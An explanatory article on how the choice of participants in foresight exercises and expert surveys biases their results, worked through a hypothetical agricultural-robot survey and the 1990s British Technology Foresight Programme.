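# Who is asked in foresight exercises and expert surveys, and how missing groups bias the results

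## What are foresight exercises and expert surveys, and whose answers do they collect?

A foresight exercise is an organised consultation about future developments, usually meant to set priorities for research or policy. In an expert survey, organisers ask people they consider knowledgeable a fixed set of questions, often about what will happen and when. Governments, companies and research funders use both when past data are of little help. Bolger and Wright, who write on methods for eliciting expert judgment, hold that looking ahead requires such judgment unless the problem is routine and short-term and objective data are plentiful. New technologies seldom meet these conditions.

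Foresight is a looser term than expert survey. *Navigating foresight in a sea of expectations* describes it as "the articulation of possible futures", which can include workshops and scenario writing as well as questionnaires. *Technology foresight* gives the example of a series of exercises through the 1990s that identified "critical technologies" for the United States. Belton, Cuhls and Wright (2022) examined 42 large technology foresight surveys, a type that dates from the 1960s, and report an average of about 2,000 participants and up to about 450 items. Most panels are far smaller. *Delphi Technique in Health Sciences* maps twelve earlier reviews, and in one of them the median study invited 17 experts.

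Suppose a ministry of agriculture has money for research on apple-picking robots. Its staff want to know how soon the robots will be good enough for ordinary orchards and which remaining problems they should pay to solve.

### Ways of asking

The ministry might run a Delphi survey, which has several anonymous rounds in which respondents see the group's earlier answers and may revise their own. The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, developed the method in the 1950s. Staff, often helped by a few experts, start by writing statements about the future, such as "by 2035 robots will pick more than half of the country's apples". Each panellist then answers alone, giving a probability and perhaps a reason. The organisers work out the average and send it back with the reasons. A panellist who wrote 20% might learn that the average is 55%, read that cameras have become better at finding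 fruit behind leaves, and either move to 35% or keep the original answer. The organisers repeat this process until they meet a stopping rule, which may be a number of rounds, a deadline or a measure of agreement such as a narrow interquartile range (the span that holds the middle half of the answers).

Software can now replace the rounds of a Delphi survey with a running tally of answers. Beiderbeck, Frevel and colleagues (2021), in *Preparing, conducting, and analyzing Delphi surveys*, describe a "real-time" Delphi in which 110 experts judged 15 statements about the effects of COVID-19 on European football. They closed the survey after eight weeks, when the experts still disagreed on some statements, and they argue that disagreement among experts is a valid result.

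Anonymity is meant to stop a senior or forceful panellist from swaying the others. Some organisers give it up so that panellists can debate directly. i2Insights' *Generating evidence using the Delphi method* (2023), written by a RAND researcher, describes a modified Delphi with a moderated discussion between two rounds of ratings. The discussion is usually held in person, which limits the panel to 18 people. RAND researchers later built an online version, ExpertLens, partly to widen the pool of people who could count as experts.

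*Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods, cites work by Rowe and Wright that found Delphi groups can forecast more accurately than groups using unstructured methods. This finding is about how to question a panel and leaves open who should be on it. The same review lists the difficulty of identifying a real expert as a common drawback of expert panels.

A one-off expert survey is simpler because respondents don't see each other's answers. The organisers can question thousands of people cheaply, but they learn little about how any of them would respond to a good counter-argument. For instance, the research project AI Impacts has surveyed published AI researchers about the arrival of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), its term for unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

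In a standing forecasting panel, the same people answer new questions over months or years, and the organisers can compare their forecasts with events. The geopolitical forecasting tournaments of the 2010s worked this way. Their organisers called the most accurate 2% of participants "superforecasters", and the word now covers anyone chosen for an unusually accurate record in earlier tournaments.

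### The people around a technology

Several kinds of people could tell the ministry something about picking robots. A researcher studies how a machine can recognise ripe fruit. A developer builds the robot. An innovative firm brings new products or processes to market, and may be young and small, such as a six-person company that sells a soft gripper. In discussions of AI, a deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its own operations or services. Here it is the orchard business that uses the robots, usually after buying them from another company. A user works with the technology without having developed it, like the foreman who restarts the robot when it jams. An affected person, such as a seasonal picker replaced by the robot, may never touch it.

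One person can hold several of these roles. A grower who designs a gripper, sells it to neighbours and uses it in her own orchard is a developer, innovator, deployer and user. Questionnaires with a single box for "sector" don't record this overlap. They also tend to group the company that makes a robot with the company that buys it under "industry", although the two may disagree about most things, from price to reliability.

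### Forecasts and priorities

The ministry has two questions. The first, how soon robots will pick half the apples, calls for a forecast, which people can later check by counting the apples. Organisers often score forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. The panellist who stuck at 20% scores 0.04 if the robots fall short of half and 0.64 if they reach it. The second question, what the ministry should fund or fear most, is about priorities. No later event can settle it, because the answer depends on whose needs count and for how much.

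One questionnaire can collect both predictions and preferences. Beiderbeck and colleagues asked for the probability of each statement and, on separate scales, for its impact and desirability. Separate scales are a sensible precaution because people tend to think that what they want is likely. A Delphi can also collect priorities alone. For *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), a panel of experts scored research questions and methods to decide which deserved attention first. Unlike a forecast, their ranking can't be checked against later events.

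Leaving out a group can make a forecast less accurate or more accurate. Suppose the ministry forgets to ask the foremen, who know that the robots stall when the leaves are wet. The researchers, who test in dry greenhouses, then give a date that is too early, and the foremen's answers would have moved the forecast later. But the foremen might equally have seen only a bad machine from five years ago, in which case their answers would have made a good forecast worse. Showing that the foremen would have answered differently is therefore not enough to show that including them would have made the forecast more accurate, which needs separate evidence.

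The second claim mostly does not apply to priorities. Researchers may want money for faster grippers, growers for a robot that a village mechanic can repair, and pickers for retraining. If the ministry asks only the researchers, the result will accurately record what researchers want, but it will include growers' needs only where a researcher happens to think of them. Accuracy still matters somewhat, because any case for funding relies on forecasts that can be checked, such as whether anyone will buy a repairable robot, but there is no similar check on how one group's needs are weighed against another's.

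### How people drop out

A survey's target population is everyone whose views it is supposed to represent. Organisers draw names from a list, called the sampling frame, and invite those people to take part. The results include only the answers of those who respond.

Suppose the ministry's target population is the 1,000 people in the country with first-hand experience of picking robots. Staff use people who have published papers on the subject as their sampling frame, and invite everyone with at least two papers.

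| Stage | University researchers | Robot companies | Orchards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target population | 200 | 150 | 650 | 1,000 |
| Sampling frame | 190 | 30 | 0 | 220 |
| People invited | 92 | 8 | 0 | 100 |
| People who answer | 38 | 2 | 0 | 40 |

The ministry can report a response rate of 40%, but that figure describes only the last step. Orchards make up 65% of the target population and supply none of the answers, and they were already missing before anyone sent an email.

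Survey researchers distinguish two kinds of bias that can result. Coverage bias arises when part of the target population is missing from the sampling frame and would have answered differently. Nonresponse bias arises when invited people who don't reply would have answered differently from those who do. Here, two of the eight company employees replied, compared with 38 of the 92 researchers. Both biases require a difference in answers, so if orchard staff would have given the same answers as the researchers, their absence does not bias the result.

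Choosing whom to invite from the frame can also bias the results. The ministry's two-paper rule cut the companies' share from 14% of the list to 8% of the invitations, because company engineers publish less. If the ministry had drawn names at random, only chance would have determined who was left out. Weighting means counting some respondents more than others so that the sample matches the target population on known traits. It could restore the companies to their proper share, but two people's answers would then represent 150 people. Weighting can't correct for the missing orchards, because there are no answers from them to weight.

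Real exercises lose people at the same stages. *Impact of the Digital Transformation* (2019), an online Delphi, drew its panel from a search of academic publications. The organisers contacted 118 candidates, and 35 took part, just under 30%. The 35 came from a range of academic disciplines, but a manager who had spent ten years digitising a factory and published nothing about it could not have got on to the list.

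A high response rate may even be a sign of a narrow sampling frame. When Beiderbeck and colleagues prepared their football study, they approached 21 experts for interviews and had a response rate of 71%, compared with 16.2% for the main survey. The researchers recommend using personal networks to find interviewees, but warn that close networks bring homogeneous thinking. This matters especially at the interview stage because the interviewees helped write the statements that everyone else then judged, so a concern that none of them thought of may never have become a question.

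Delphi surveys lose more people between rounds. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, 15 of the 32 invited experts accepted, and only those who completed the first round received the list to score. Beiderbeck and colleagues analyzed only the answers of participants who had come back at least once.

Some groups are missing because it is hard to recruit enough people from each one. Beiderbeck and colleagues advise including at least 15 to 20 experts in any subgroup that organisers want to compare statistically. Four subgroups of 20 require 80 participants. Assuming a cautious response rate of 10%, organisers would have to invite 800 experts, which is more than some fields have.

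### Who counts as an expert

Most Delphi organisers would reply that they do not aim for a representative panel. *US primary care in 2029*, a Delphi on machine learning in American medicine, states that "representativeness is neither intended nor assured" for the experts on such panels, and Beiderbeck and colleagues likewise put the highest level of expertise ahead of representativeness. This is a fair defence when the panel is making a forecast, since there is little reason to poll a random sample of citizens about gripper design. It is much weaker when the panel is setting priorities, because knowing how a robot works does not tell anyone how much a picker's wages ought to matter. In both cases, the defence also assumes that the organisers can recognise expertise.

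There is little agreement on how to choose experts. In *How expert are the experts?*, Baker, Lovell and Harris (2006) complained that the literature on Delphi panels failed to debate how to define an expert in practice. Organisers may also have a stake in the choice. Loveridge observes in *Experts and foresight* that governments, companies and campaigning groups all look for expert opinion they can use to influence policy.

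*Who is an expert for foresight?* (2020), by Mauksch, von der Gracht and Gordon, is the standard survey of methods for identifying experts and reviews eight of them. The methods organisers use in practice miss different groups of people. Publications are easy to search and hard to fake, but companies keep their best results to themselves and growers do not write papers. *Delphi Technique in Health Sciences* found that the most common criteria were affiliation, years of experience and recommendation by third parties. Selection by affiliation misses people whose company is too new to be on anyone's list. Counting years of experience works badly for recent technology, such as a robot that went on sale three years ago, because it favours people who know the older machinery. Recommendation can find people without titles, but it depends on who knows whom, as does co-nomination, the systematic version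 in which experts name other experts.

Several of these criteria assume that more highly regarded and more experienced experts give better advice, which Burgman, McBride and colleagues call the social expectation hypothesis in *Expert Status and Performance*. The hypothesis is plausible, but testing it requires scoring the advice.

Other methods are meant to measure a person's knowledge more directly. Organisers can let panellists rate their own expertise, which allows anyone to qualify but favours confident people over those who are well informed but less sure of themselves. They can also set a knowledge test, but who passes depends on who writes it, because the foreman would fail a test on computer vision and the researcher would fail one on bruising. A record of accurate past forecasts is the most direct evidence for a forecasting panel. However, requiring one excludes everyone whose forecasts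 have never been scored, including nearly all growers and most researchers, and such a record does not show whose needs should come first.

A survey's definition of "expert" can exclude groups before the survey starts. *Exploring the Potential of Emerging Technologies to Meet the Care and Support Needs of Older People*, a Delphi survey, defined an expert as a professional with relevant knowledge or experience in research, development, provision or policy. This definition includes engineers, designers and care practitioners, but includes older people only if they work in the field. *Indicators for palliative care integration in primary health care* used a more careful design. Its organisers found no standard measure of a panel's quality, so they made their own, which sorts panellists into "strategic" and "operational" profiles without excluding any of them. The organisers can then check whether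 both profiles reach the same consensus. Only health professionals were eligible for either profile, so the comparison left out patients and their families.

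## How much can a missing group change the result?

The effect on an average depends on how large the missing group is and how differently its members would have answered. In a simpler version of the ministry's survey, staff ask how many years it will take for picking robots to be good enough for ordinary orchards. The people on the ministry's list make up 80% of the target population, and their mean answer is 10 years. The other 20% work in orchards and would have said 20 years on average. The mean for the whole population is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 20 = 12 years, but the ministry publishes 10.

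### People who are not on the list

The general formula takes one step. Write m for the share of the population that is missing, C for the mean answer of the people covered, and M for the mean that the missing people would have given. The population mean is (1 − m)C + mM. A survey of the covered people yields C, and subtracting the population mean from C leaves m(C − M). In words:

bias = share missing × (mean of those covered − mean of those missing)

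In the example, this is 0.2 × (10 − 20) = −2 years. The number of respondents does not appear in the formula, so the ministry can expect the same error whether it questions 40 people from its list or 4,000.

Bethlehem (2009), in *Can We Make Official Statistics with Self-Selection Web Surveys?*, applies the formula to surveys that reach only people with internet access. In 2007, this left out 46% of households in the European Union and 81% in Bulgaria. Wider access reduces the missing share, but Bethlehem warns that those still offline may differ more and more from everyone else, so the bias may not shrink. Suppose the ministry halves its missing share to 10% by adding growers who sit on research committees and say 10 years, as the researchers do. If the remaining growers would have said 30, the bias is 0.1 × (10 − 30), which is still −2 years.

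The errors from two missing groups can also cancel out. If 10% of the population work for robot companies and would have said 2 years, and another 10% work in orchards and would have said 18, the population mean is exactly 10 and the ministry's figure has no bias. Recruiting only the orchard staff would then bias the survey by raising its mean to about 10.9.

### People who do not reply

Nonresponse is less clear-cut than coverage because most invited people might reply or might not. Each has some chance of replying, which survey researchers call a response propensity. Bethlehem gives the approximate bias as:

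bias ≈ covariance of propensity and answer ÷ mean propensity

The covariance is positive if people with higher answers are more likely to reply, negative if they are less likely, and zero if answers and the likelihood of replying have no linear relation. Suppose half of the invited people would say 10 years and have a 60% chance of replying, and the other half would say 20 years and have a 20% chance. The true mean is 15 years. The covariance is −1 and the mean propensity is 0.4, so the bias is −1/0.4 = −2.5 years and the survey's mean is 12.5 years.

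A low response rate therefore doesn't bias the result if everyone is equally likely to reply, and raising the rate can increase bias. If reminders raised the first group's chance of replying to 90% and the second's only to 25%, the response rate would rise from 40% to 57.5%, but the bias would grow from −2.5 to about −2.8 years. The US National Academies warn that extraordinary efforts to persuade reluctant people to respond may increase bias in some estimates.

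A low response rate increases how large the bias can be. Bethlehem compares Dutch official surveys, which draw random samples and get replies from around 70% of the people sampled, with a web survey that was open to anyone and that about 170,000 people filled in. The largest possible bias is 0.65 standard deviations for the official surveys and 8.61 for the web survey, roughly 13 times as much. Actual biases are usually well below these limits. Bethlehem cites the 2006 Dutch election as evidence that self-selection matters in practice. Three polls using web panels missed the parties' results by an average of 1.27 to 2.00 seats, even after weighting, while a survey based on a random sample missed by an average of 0.36. The random-sample survey also used face-to-face interviews, so self-selection may not explain the whole difference.

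### Why 3,000 answers can be worth 71

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an identity that covers every way of dropping out at once:

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here f is the fraction of the population whose answers the organisers have, σ is the standard deviation of answers across the population, and ρ is the correlation between a person's answer and whether the survey includes it (1 if it does, 0 if it doesn't). The identity is exact however people came to respond, as long as their answers are recorded correctly. It also reproduces the ministry's error. If everyone on the list says exactly 10 and everyone else says exactly 20, then ρ = −1, f = 0.8 and σ = 4, so the error is −1 × 0.5 × 4 = −2 years.

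Suppose that 15% of a population of 20,000 researchers answer a survey, and that ρ is 0.05, a correlation most people would call tiny. The error is 0.05 × √(0.85/0.15) × σ, or about 0.119σ. A random sample of n people has a typical error of about σ/√n, which equals 0.119σ when n is 71, so the 3,000 answers are about as accurate as a random sample of 71 people.

Suppose half of the 20,000 researchers expect some technology within ten years. A ρ of 0.05 then means that 16.8% of that half reply, compared with 13.2% of the other half. Few organisers would notice such a gap, but it turns a true figure of 50% into a survey result of 56%. The usual margin of error for 3,000 people is about 1.8 percentage points, so the organisers would publish a range of roughly 54% to 58%, which excludes the true figure.

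More respondents do not remove this error. With 6,000 answers and the same ρ, it falls from 6 points to just under 4, but the margin of error shrinks too. The error is √(N − 1) × ρ when measured in standard errors for a random sample of the same size, where N is the population size. That is about 7 in this example, however many people reply. Meng describes the result as "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves". From a large survey before the 2016 US presidential election, he estimated a ρ of about −0.005 for people reporting that they would vote for Donald Trump. At that value, answers from 2.3 million voters would be about as accurate as 400 from a random sample. *unrepresentative big surveys* (2021), a post on a statistics blog, includes the argument that error bars should show the total error, not just the sampling error.

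Extra respondents help if they lower ρ. Reducing ρ by a fifth raises the effective sample size by more than half, because the effective sample size varies with 1/ρ². A ministry with money for 500 more interviews would probably do better to interview people unlike those who have already replied.

The damage is smaller in small fields. With the same ρ of 0.05, the ministry's 40 answers from a population of 1,000 would be about as accurate as 17 randomly drawn ones. Even a random draw from 1,000 people typically gives a ρ of about 0.03 in either direction, so chance matters about as much as selection in a field of this size.

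Nobody can calculate ρ from the survey alone, because the data cover only people who replied. Meng could calculate it for the election because officials later counted the votes. There is no such count of what all researchers think about a future technology, so the 0.05 above is only an illustration. Organisers can compare people who replied with people who didn't on traits known for both groups, as AI Impacts has done, or borrow a plausible range for ρ from similar surveys, as Meng suggests.

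### When a ranking changes

Foresight organisers often care more about which topic ranks first than about the average scores. Suppose researchers, scoring out of 10, give topic A, faster grippers, a 9 and topic B, robots that a village mechanic can repair, a 6. Users would give A a 4 and B a 9. If users have a share w of the weight, A's average is 9 − 5w and B's is 6 + 3w. The two are equal when w = 3/8, so B ranks first once users have more than 37.5% of the weight.

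| Weight of users | Topic A | Topic B | First |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.0 | 6.0 | A |
| 20% | 8.0 | 6.6 | A |
| 37.5% | 7.1 | 7.1 | tie |
| 50% | 6.5 | 7.5 | B |
| 65% | 5.8 | 8.0 | B |

The turning point is the researchers' lead for A (3 points) divided by the sum of that lead and the users' lead for B (5 points). If the researchers had scored B at 8.5, their lead would have been half a point, and users would have needed only about 9% of the weight to change the ranking. If users had simply marked more harshly, scoring both topics three points below the researchers, the averages would fall but A would stay first at any weight. The size of the bias in a survey's scores therefore doesn't determine whether its ranking is right, and even a small bias can put the wrong topic first.

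There is also no single correct way to weight the groups. Orchards made up 65% of the ministry's target population, so weighting each group by its size would put B first. But a ministry could just as reasonably weight people by how much the decision will affect them, or give each group equal weight.

Weighting cannot correct for a questionnaire that leaves out the missing group's topic. Suppose foremen care most about topic C, cameras that work when the leaves are wet. They would score it 10, and researchers, if asked, would score it 7. With equal weights, C would average 8.5 and beat both A and B. But if only researchers drafted the questionnaire and none of them thought of wet leaves, there are no scores for C, and reweighting the scores for A and B cannot show that C would have ranked first.

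A space for respondents' own suggestions helps overlooked groups, but organised groups can use it too. Bethlehem describes a 2005 Dutch book prize for which the public could vote online for a nominated title or name another. More than 90,000 people voted, and 72% chose a new Bible translation that was not on the list, after a campaign by Bible societies, a Christian broadcaster and a Christian newspaper.

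### Bounds that assume nothing about the missing

The examples so far have supplied the missing people's answers, which nobody has in a real survey. If the scale has a lowest and a highest value, though, it is still possible to calculate how far the result could move. The lower bound assumes that every missing person would have given the lowest answer, and the upper bound assumes that every one would have given the highest. *Censoring of Outcomes and Regressors Due to Survey Nonresponse* (Horowitz and Manski, 1995) develops these worst-case bounds and traces the idea to a 1954 study of the Kinsey report on sexual behaviour. The distance between the bounds is the length of the scale multiplied by the share of people missing.

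Horowitz and Manski use the example of a survey that began following young Americans in 1979. It had sought interviews with 6,812 people, and by 1991 the employment status of 18.4% of them was unknown. Of the rest, 78.0% had jobs. The overall employment rate was therefore 63.6% if none of the missing people worked and 82.1% if all of them did. Sampling error added only about one point at each end, so the missing answers were by far the larger source of uncertainty. The survey's own weights gave an estimate of 79.6%. Horowitz and Manski point out that this estimate is correct only if 86.7% of the missing people had jobs, although other researchers had found that people who dropped out were less likely to work than people who stayed.

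Worst-case bounds sometimes show that a missing group cannot change the ranking. If topics are scored from 0 to 10 and the missing users carry 20% of the weight, topic A's average must be between 7.2 and 9.2 and topic B's between 4.8 and 6.8, so A ranks first whatever the users think. This holds until the missing share reaches about 23%.

The bounds are close to useless when the response rate is low. In the survey that 15% of researchers answered, 56% of respondents expected the technology within ten years. The share among all 20,000 could be anything from 8% to 93%. Horowitz and Manski call their approach "unabashedly conservative" and defend it as common ground for researchers who disagree about which assumptions are reasonable. In practice, most organisers will want to assume something, and a modest option is to limit how much the missing people could differ from those who answered. Suppose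 orchard staff are 20% of the population and the ministry is confident that their mean would be within five years of the researchers' mean of 10. The coverage formula then limits the bias to one year. The ministry has to defend the five-year limit, but others can at least see that assumption and challenge it.

### Means and medians

When a question asks for a date, a respondent can say 1,000 years or never, so the mean has no upper bound. The median (the middle answer) avoids this problem, which is one reason to report it. Suppose eight researchers answer 6, 8, 9, 10, 10, 11, 12 and 14 years, so that the mean and median are both 10. Adding two missing users who would each have said 20 years moves the mean to 12 but the median only to 10.5. If those users had said 100 years instead, the mean would be 28 and the median would still be 10.5.

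*Partial Identification*, a set of notes on econometrics, gives Manski's bounds for medians and other percentiles. With 20% of people missing, the population's median must fall between the 37.5th and 62.5th percentiles of the answers collected. If 80 of 100 people answer and the missing 20 would all have given later dates than everyone else, the median for all 100 is at about the 50th of the 80 answers, the 62.5th percentile. If the missing 20 would all have given earlier dates, it is at about the 30th answer, the 37.5th percentile.

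A missing group can sometimes change the median more than the mean. If 55 of 100 researchers say 10 years and 45 say 50 years, the mean is 28 and the median is 10. Adding 25 users who all say 50 raises the mean to 32.4 and the median to 50. This can happen whenever respondents form two camps of similar size, so a median is much easier to trust when the organisers also publish the spread of answers.

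### Changes in who answers

A repeated survey can show a trend even when nobody has changed their mind. Engelberg, Manski and Williams (2009), in *Assessing the Temporal Variation of Macroeconomic Forecasts*, imagine four forecasters, two expecting 4% inflation and two expecting 2%, for an average of 3%. If one of those expecting 2% skips the next round, the average rises to 3.3%, and if one of those expecting 4% skips it instead, the average falls to 2.7%.

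Engelberg and colleagues then examine the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia runs every quarter. Between 1992 and 2006, an average of 43 or 44 forecasters took part in at least one of two surveys held a year apart, but only about 25 took part in both. Differences between forecasters also lasted, as those who expected high inflation one year tended to expect it the next. In early 2008 the bank announced that the growth forecast for the current quarter had dropped from 2.2% to 0.7% since the previous survey. Between those two surveys, 6 forecasters left, 8 joined and 42 stayed. Engelberg and colleagues don't claim that this turnover caused the drop, only that readers can't rule it out from the published averages. They recommend following individual forecasters or a fixed group. Johnson, Luciani and colleagues (2026) describe similar artificial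 jumps in the European Central Bank's survey of forecasters, where people also skip rounds and return after long gaps.

### When a missing group would make a forecast better

The coverage and nonresponse formulas measure how far a survey's result is from what the whole target population thinks, not from what happens. If the robots in the first example are ready after 9 years, the ministry's biased figure of 10 will have been a better forecast than the 12 that a complete survey would have given.

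A different identity connects the accuracy of an average forecast to the forecasts that go into it:

squared error of the average = average squared error − spread of the forecasts

The spread is the average squared difference between each forecast and the group's average. The identity comes from splitting each forecaster's error into two parts, the difference between the forecast and the group's average and the difference between that average and the truth. Squaring the sum of these parts and averaging over the group makes the cross terms vanish, because differences from an average add up to zero. Rearranging the remaining terms gives the identity. Scott Page of the University of Michigan calls it the Diversity Prediction Theorem. *The Robustness of the Diversity Prediction Theorem I* (2023), a philosophy blog post, stresses that it is a mathematical fact and not an empirical finding.

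Suppose the true answer is 10 years and researchers estimate 14, so their squared error is 16. The ministry then adds users and gives the two groups equal weight.

| Users say | New average | Average squared error | Spread | Squared error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 11 | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| 18 | 16 | 40 | 4 | 36 |
| 4 | 9 | 26 | 25 | 1 |

Adding users who say 8 improves the average forecast and adding users who say 18 makes it worse, although the spread rises from zero in both cases. In the last row, users who say 4 are further from the truth than the researchers are, but they err in the opposite direction, so the average improves just as much as it does with users who say 8. A group can therefore be worth adding even if its own forecasts are poor.

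The theorem guarantees that a panel's average forecast has a squared error no larger than the expected squared error of a member of that panel picked at random. People sometimes cite it as proof that a more diverse panel forecasts better, but it does not show whether a panel with users beats one without them, because adding users changes the members' average squared error as well as the spread of their forecasts. The theorem applies to means, so a survey that reports medians cannot rely on it directly. It does work for probabilities scored with the Brier score, which is a squared error. Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, prove related results for other measures of error when combining machine-learning models.

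Page also gives a version for the expected squared error of the average of n forecasts: B² + Var/n + Cov × (n − 1)/n. B is the forecasters' average bias, Var is the average variance of their individual forecasts and Cov is the average covariance between pairs of forecasters, or how much they err together. If B is 4 years, Var is 25 and Cov is 5, the expected squared error is 41 for one researcher, 23 for ten and just over 21 for a thousand. Adding more researchers of the same kind can't bring it below 21, because they share the same bias and many of the same mistakes. Giving half the weight to users whose bias is −2 would reduce B to 1 and B² from 16 to 1, while users with a bias of +8 would raise B² to 36. Organisers need to score both groups' forecasts against events to find out which kind of users they have.

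## Who gets on to technology foresight panels, and what happens when innovative firms are missing?

In 1994 the British government launched the Technology Foresight Programme to identify the technologies that would do most for the country's economy and quality of life, and to steer public research money towards them. The reasoning was that the UK had to be selective because it carried out only about 5% of the world's science, according to *Science Shaping the Future?* (1997), a review by POST, Parliament's science and technology office. Fifteen panels covered sectors from chemicals to retail, overseen by a steering group under the government's chief scientific adviser. The programme is a useful case because several participants and observers left accounts of how the organisers chose people.

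### How the British organisers filled their panels

Before looking for panel members, the organisers had to divide the economy into sectors. The Royal Society, the UK's academy of sciences, complained in *Technology foresight* that the division seemed arbitrary and that topics spanning two panels were not considered adequately. A company whose sensors were used in both orchards and hospitals might have had no obvious panel to join, even if the organisers searched thoroughly for members.

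The organisers then looked for people by co-nomination, in which each expert named can go on to name others. Luke Georghiou, who led the team supporting the panels, explained the procedure in a letter to Times Higher Education, *Defining the tools for Foresight job* (1995). Almost 1,400 people returned forms describing their own expertise and giving just under 6,000 names in total, about four each. More than half of the programme's participants came from this list. The steering group appointed the panels themselves and tried to have the main interests represented.

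Each panel then chose the experts who would receive its Delphi questionnaire, and 2,585 people returned one. The panels also ran regional workshops, contacted organisations directly and surveyed about 50 selected experts on important trends. An expert whom the panel members did not know could still attend a workshop, but was unlikely to get a questionnaire.

The Royal Society counted about 10,000 people who took part in some way, but they did not have equal influence. Both the Royal Society and POST report that the panels made little use of the Delphi results. The panels produced 360 recommendations, but none of them ranked its final list, so the steering group did the ranking. In March 1995 its members received a "voting paper" with more than 20 widely applicable technologies, Times Higher Education reported, and the group eventually settled on 27 priority themes. A small company that filled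 in a Delphi form therefore counted among the 10,000, but its answers may have had no effect on the list that guided funding.

### Why nominations favour the well connected

A chain of nominations can produce a lopsided list even if everyone names people in good faith. Suppose the ministry of agriculture uses co-nomination to find experts on crop-picking robots. University researchers give 90% of their nominations to other researchers and 10% to people in companies. People in companies split theirs equally between the two groups. If the ministry starts by asking only researchers, people in companies receive 10% of the nominations in the first wave, 14% in the second and 15.6% in the third, and their share levels off at 16.7%.

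Starting with company people raises their share only temporarily. It is 50% in the first wave, 30% in the second and 22% in the third, and it keeps falling towards the same 16.7%. That limit depends only on whom each group tends to name, assuming that everyone names the same number of people, everyone replies and the chain does not run out of new names. It would be the same if companies employed 60% of the country's experts on picking robots.

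Personal reputation also affects who gets nominated. Suppose that each colleague who knows a person's work has a 5% chance of naming that person. Someone known to 40 colleagues then has an 87% chance of getting at least one nomination, compared with 19% for someone known to four. If the ministry requires at least two nominations, to guard against people naming their friends, the chances fall to 60% and 1.4%. This raises the better-known person's advantage from about fivefold to more than fortyfold.

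The founder of a young company is probably like the person with four colleagues, having had little time to become known and some reason to keep quiet about the product. This arithmetic doesn't show that the founder would give better advice, since people are often well known because they are good at what they do.

Ben Gill, deputy president of the National Farmers' Union, sat on the British panel for agriculture, natural resources and environment. In *We must use the technology*, Gill (1995) wrote that few people in certain areas had understood what the organisers wanted from them, so the nominations did not cover the panels' full breadth. He said the organisers eventually fixed this, but the process lost some credibility. Georghiou replied that Gill's account was misleading and that co-nomination had been a carefully controlled survey, but he did not address whether some areas had been short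 of names.

The organisers introduced co-nomination because people wanted the programme to reach well beyond the usual members of government advisory committees. Georghiou called the established method "BOGSAT", an American acronym for a bunch of guys sat around a table. Co-nomination is a poor substitute for a random sample of a known population, but few ministries have a list from which to draw one, and co-nomination probably reaches further than inviting people a minister already knows.

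### Who takes part in national exercises

Business as a whole was well represented in British foresight. In the second round, about half of the panel members came from business, and industrialists chaired eight of the 13 panels that the Office of Science and Technology managed between 1999 and 2002. A minister gave these figures in *Foresight Round*, in Hansard, the official record of Parliament. Another answer, in Hansard (2001), put the membership of the panels and their 64 task forces at 500 to 600 people, of whom 90 (15% to 18%) were officials.

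*Das ExpertInnen-Delphi* (Aichholzer, 2002) describes seven parallel Delphi surveys that the Austrian Academy of Sciences ran between 1996 and 1998, each on a problem such as lifelong learning or environmentally sound building. The organisers sorted potential participants into three categories and chose people for each survey so that the categories were as evenly represented as possible. The categories were research, companies, and administration and associations, the last of which included consumer and user representatives and non-governmental organisations.

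Working groups of 14 to 23 people, with 128 members in all, first wrote 271 statements about possible innovations. In the main survey, 1,638 people answered the first round (a response rate of 45.7%) and 1,127 answered the second (71.2%). The first rate implies that the organisers approached about 3,600 people, so roughly 31% of them stayed to the end. Even if the invitations were evenly balanced, the final group of respondents may not have been. The full Austrian exercise, which included a second set of surveys on society and culture, involved about 250 experts on panels and around 3,200 survey respondents, according to *Review and Analysis of National Foresight* (2003).

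Within each category, the Austrian organisers looked for signs of a high professional reputation. Aichholzer lists nomination by colleagues, a senior post or university chair, membership of leading committees, research grants and professional prizes. For lifelong learning, the companies they had in mind included telecoms operators, publishers and makers of educational software, and they also considered heads of training at large firms. A two-year-old software company would fit one of these headings but have no prize, committee seat or grant. Sector quotas can balance companies against universities, but they don't make the chosen companies any more likely to be new.

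Japan has run national Delphi surveys of large numbers of scientists and engineers about every five years since the early 1970s. Georghiou cited a poll in which most participating Japanese firms said the exercise was useful for planning their research and business projects. This is good evidence that participants valued it, but a poll of participants leaves out the firms that did not take part.

Belton and colleagues evaluated 42 large technology surveys and found that organisers seldom asked respondents to give reasons for their answers. They suspect that organisers design these surveys partly to show that many experts took part. Leaving out reasons disadvantages small groups most. If 100 of 2,000 respondents come from young companies, their scores hardly move the average. Their best chance of changing the result is to tell the other 1,900 something they did not know, which they cannot do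 in a questionnaire that collects only numbers.

### Small and young companies

Figures for "industry" or "business" do not show how many of the companies were small, let alone new. When a member of Parliament asked how far small and medium-sized firms were taking part in the British programme, the minister replied, without giving a count, that people with a small business background sat on "a number of" panels. Her answer, in Hansard's *Foresight Programme*, also said that small and medium-sized firms made up over half of the companies in 19 new programmes under LINK, a government scheme for joint research by universities and industry. These programmes put into effect priorities that the panels had already set. Small firms were plainly willing to work with the programme, but there is much better evidence that they carried out its priorities than that they helped to choose them.

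Official lists of innovative companies can also leave out the smallest ones. The core of the European Union's Community Innovation Survey covers only enterprises with at least ten employees. Many start-ups begin below this threshold, and some never reach it. A ministry that used the survey as a sampling frame would miss the six-person company with the soft gripper, no matter how new its product was.

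Companies on the list may still decline, and taking part requires a lot of unpaid time. According to Aichholzer, respondents to the British and German Delphi surveys had to judge more than 100 statements in many fields on over a dozen criteria each, which makes more than 1,200 judgments. The Austrian organisers cut this to between 30 and 42 statements with six criteria each, or about 250 judgments at most, plus some lists of policy measures. Panel membership takes even more time. The Royal Society reported that the British panels met so often, and their members were so senior, that it was hard to keep the same people coming. The members' employers bore most of the cost. A company with 5,000 staff can spare a director for a day more easily than a company of six can spare its founder, so small firms probably drop out more often, but this is a guess based on the workload, not a measured difference.

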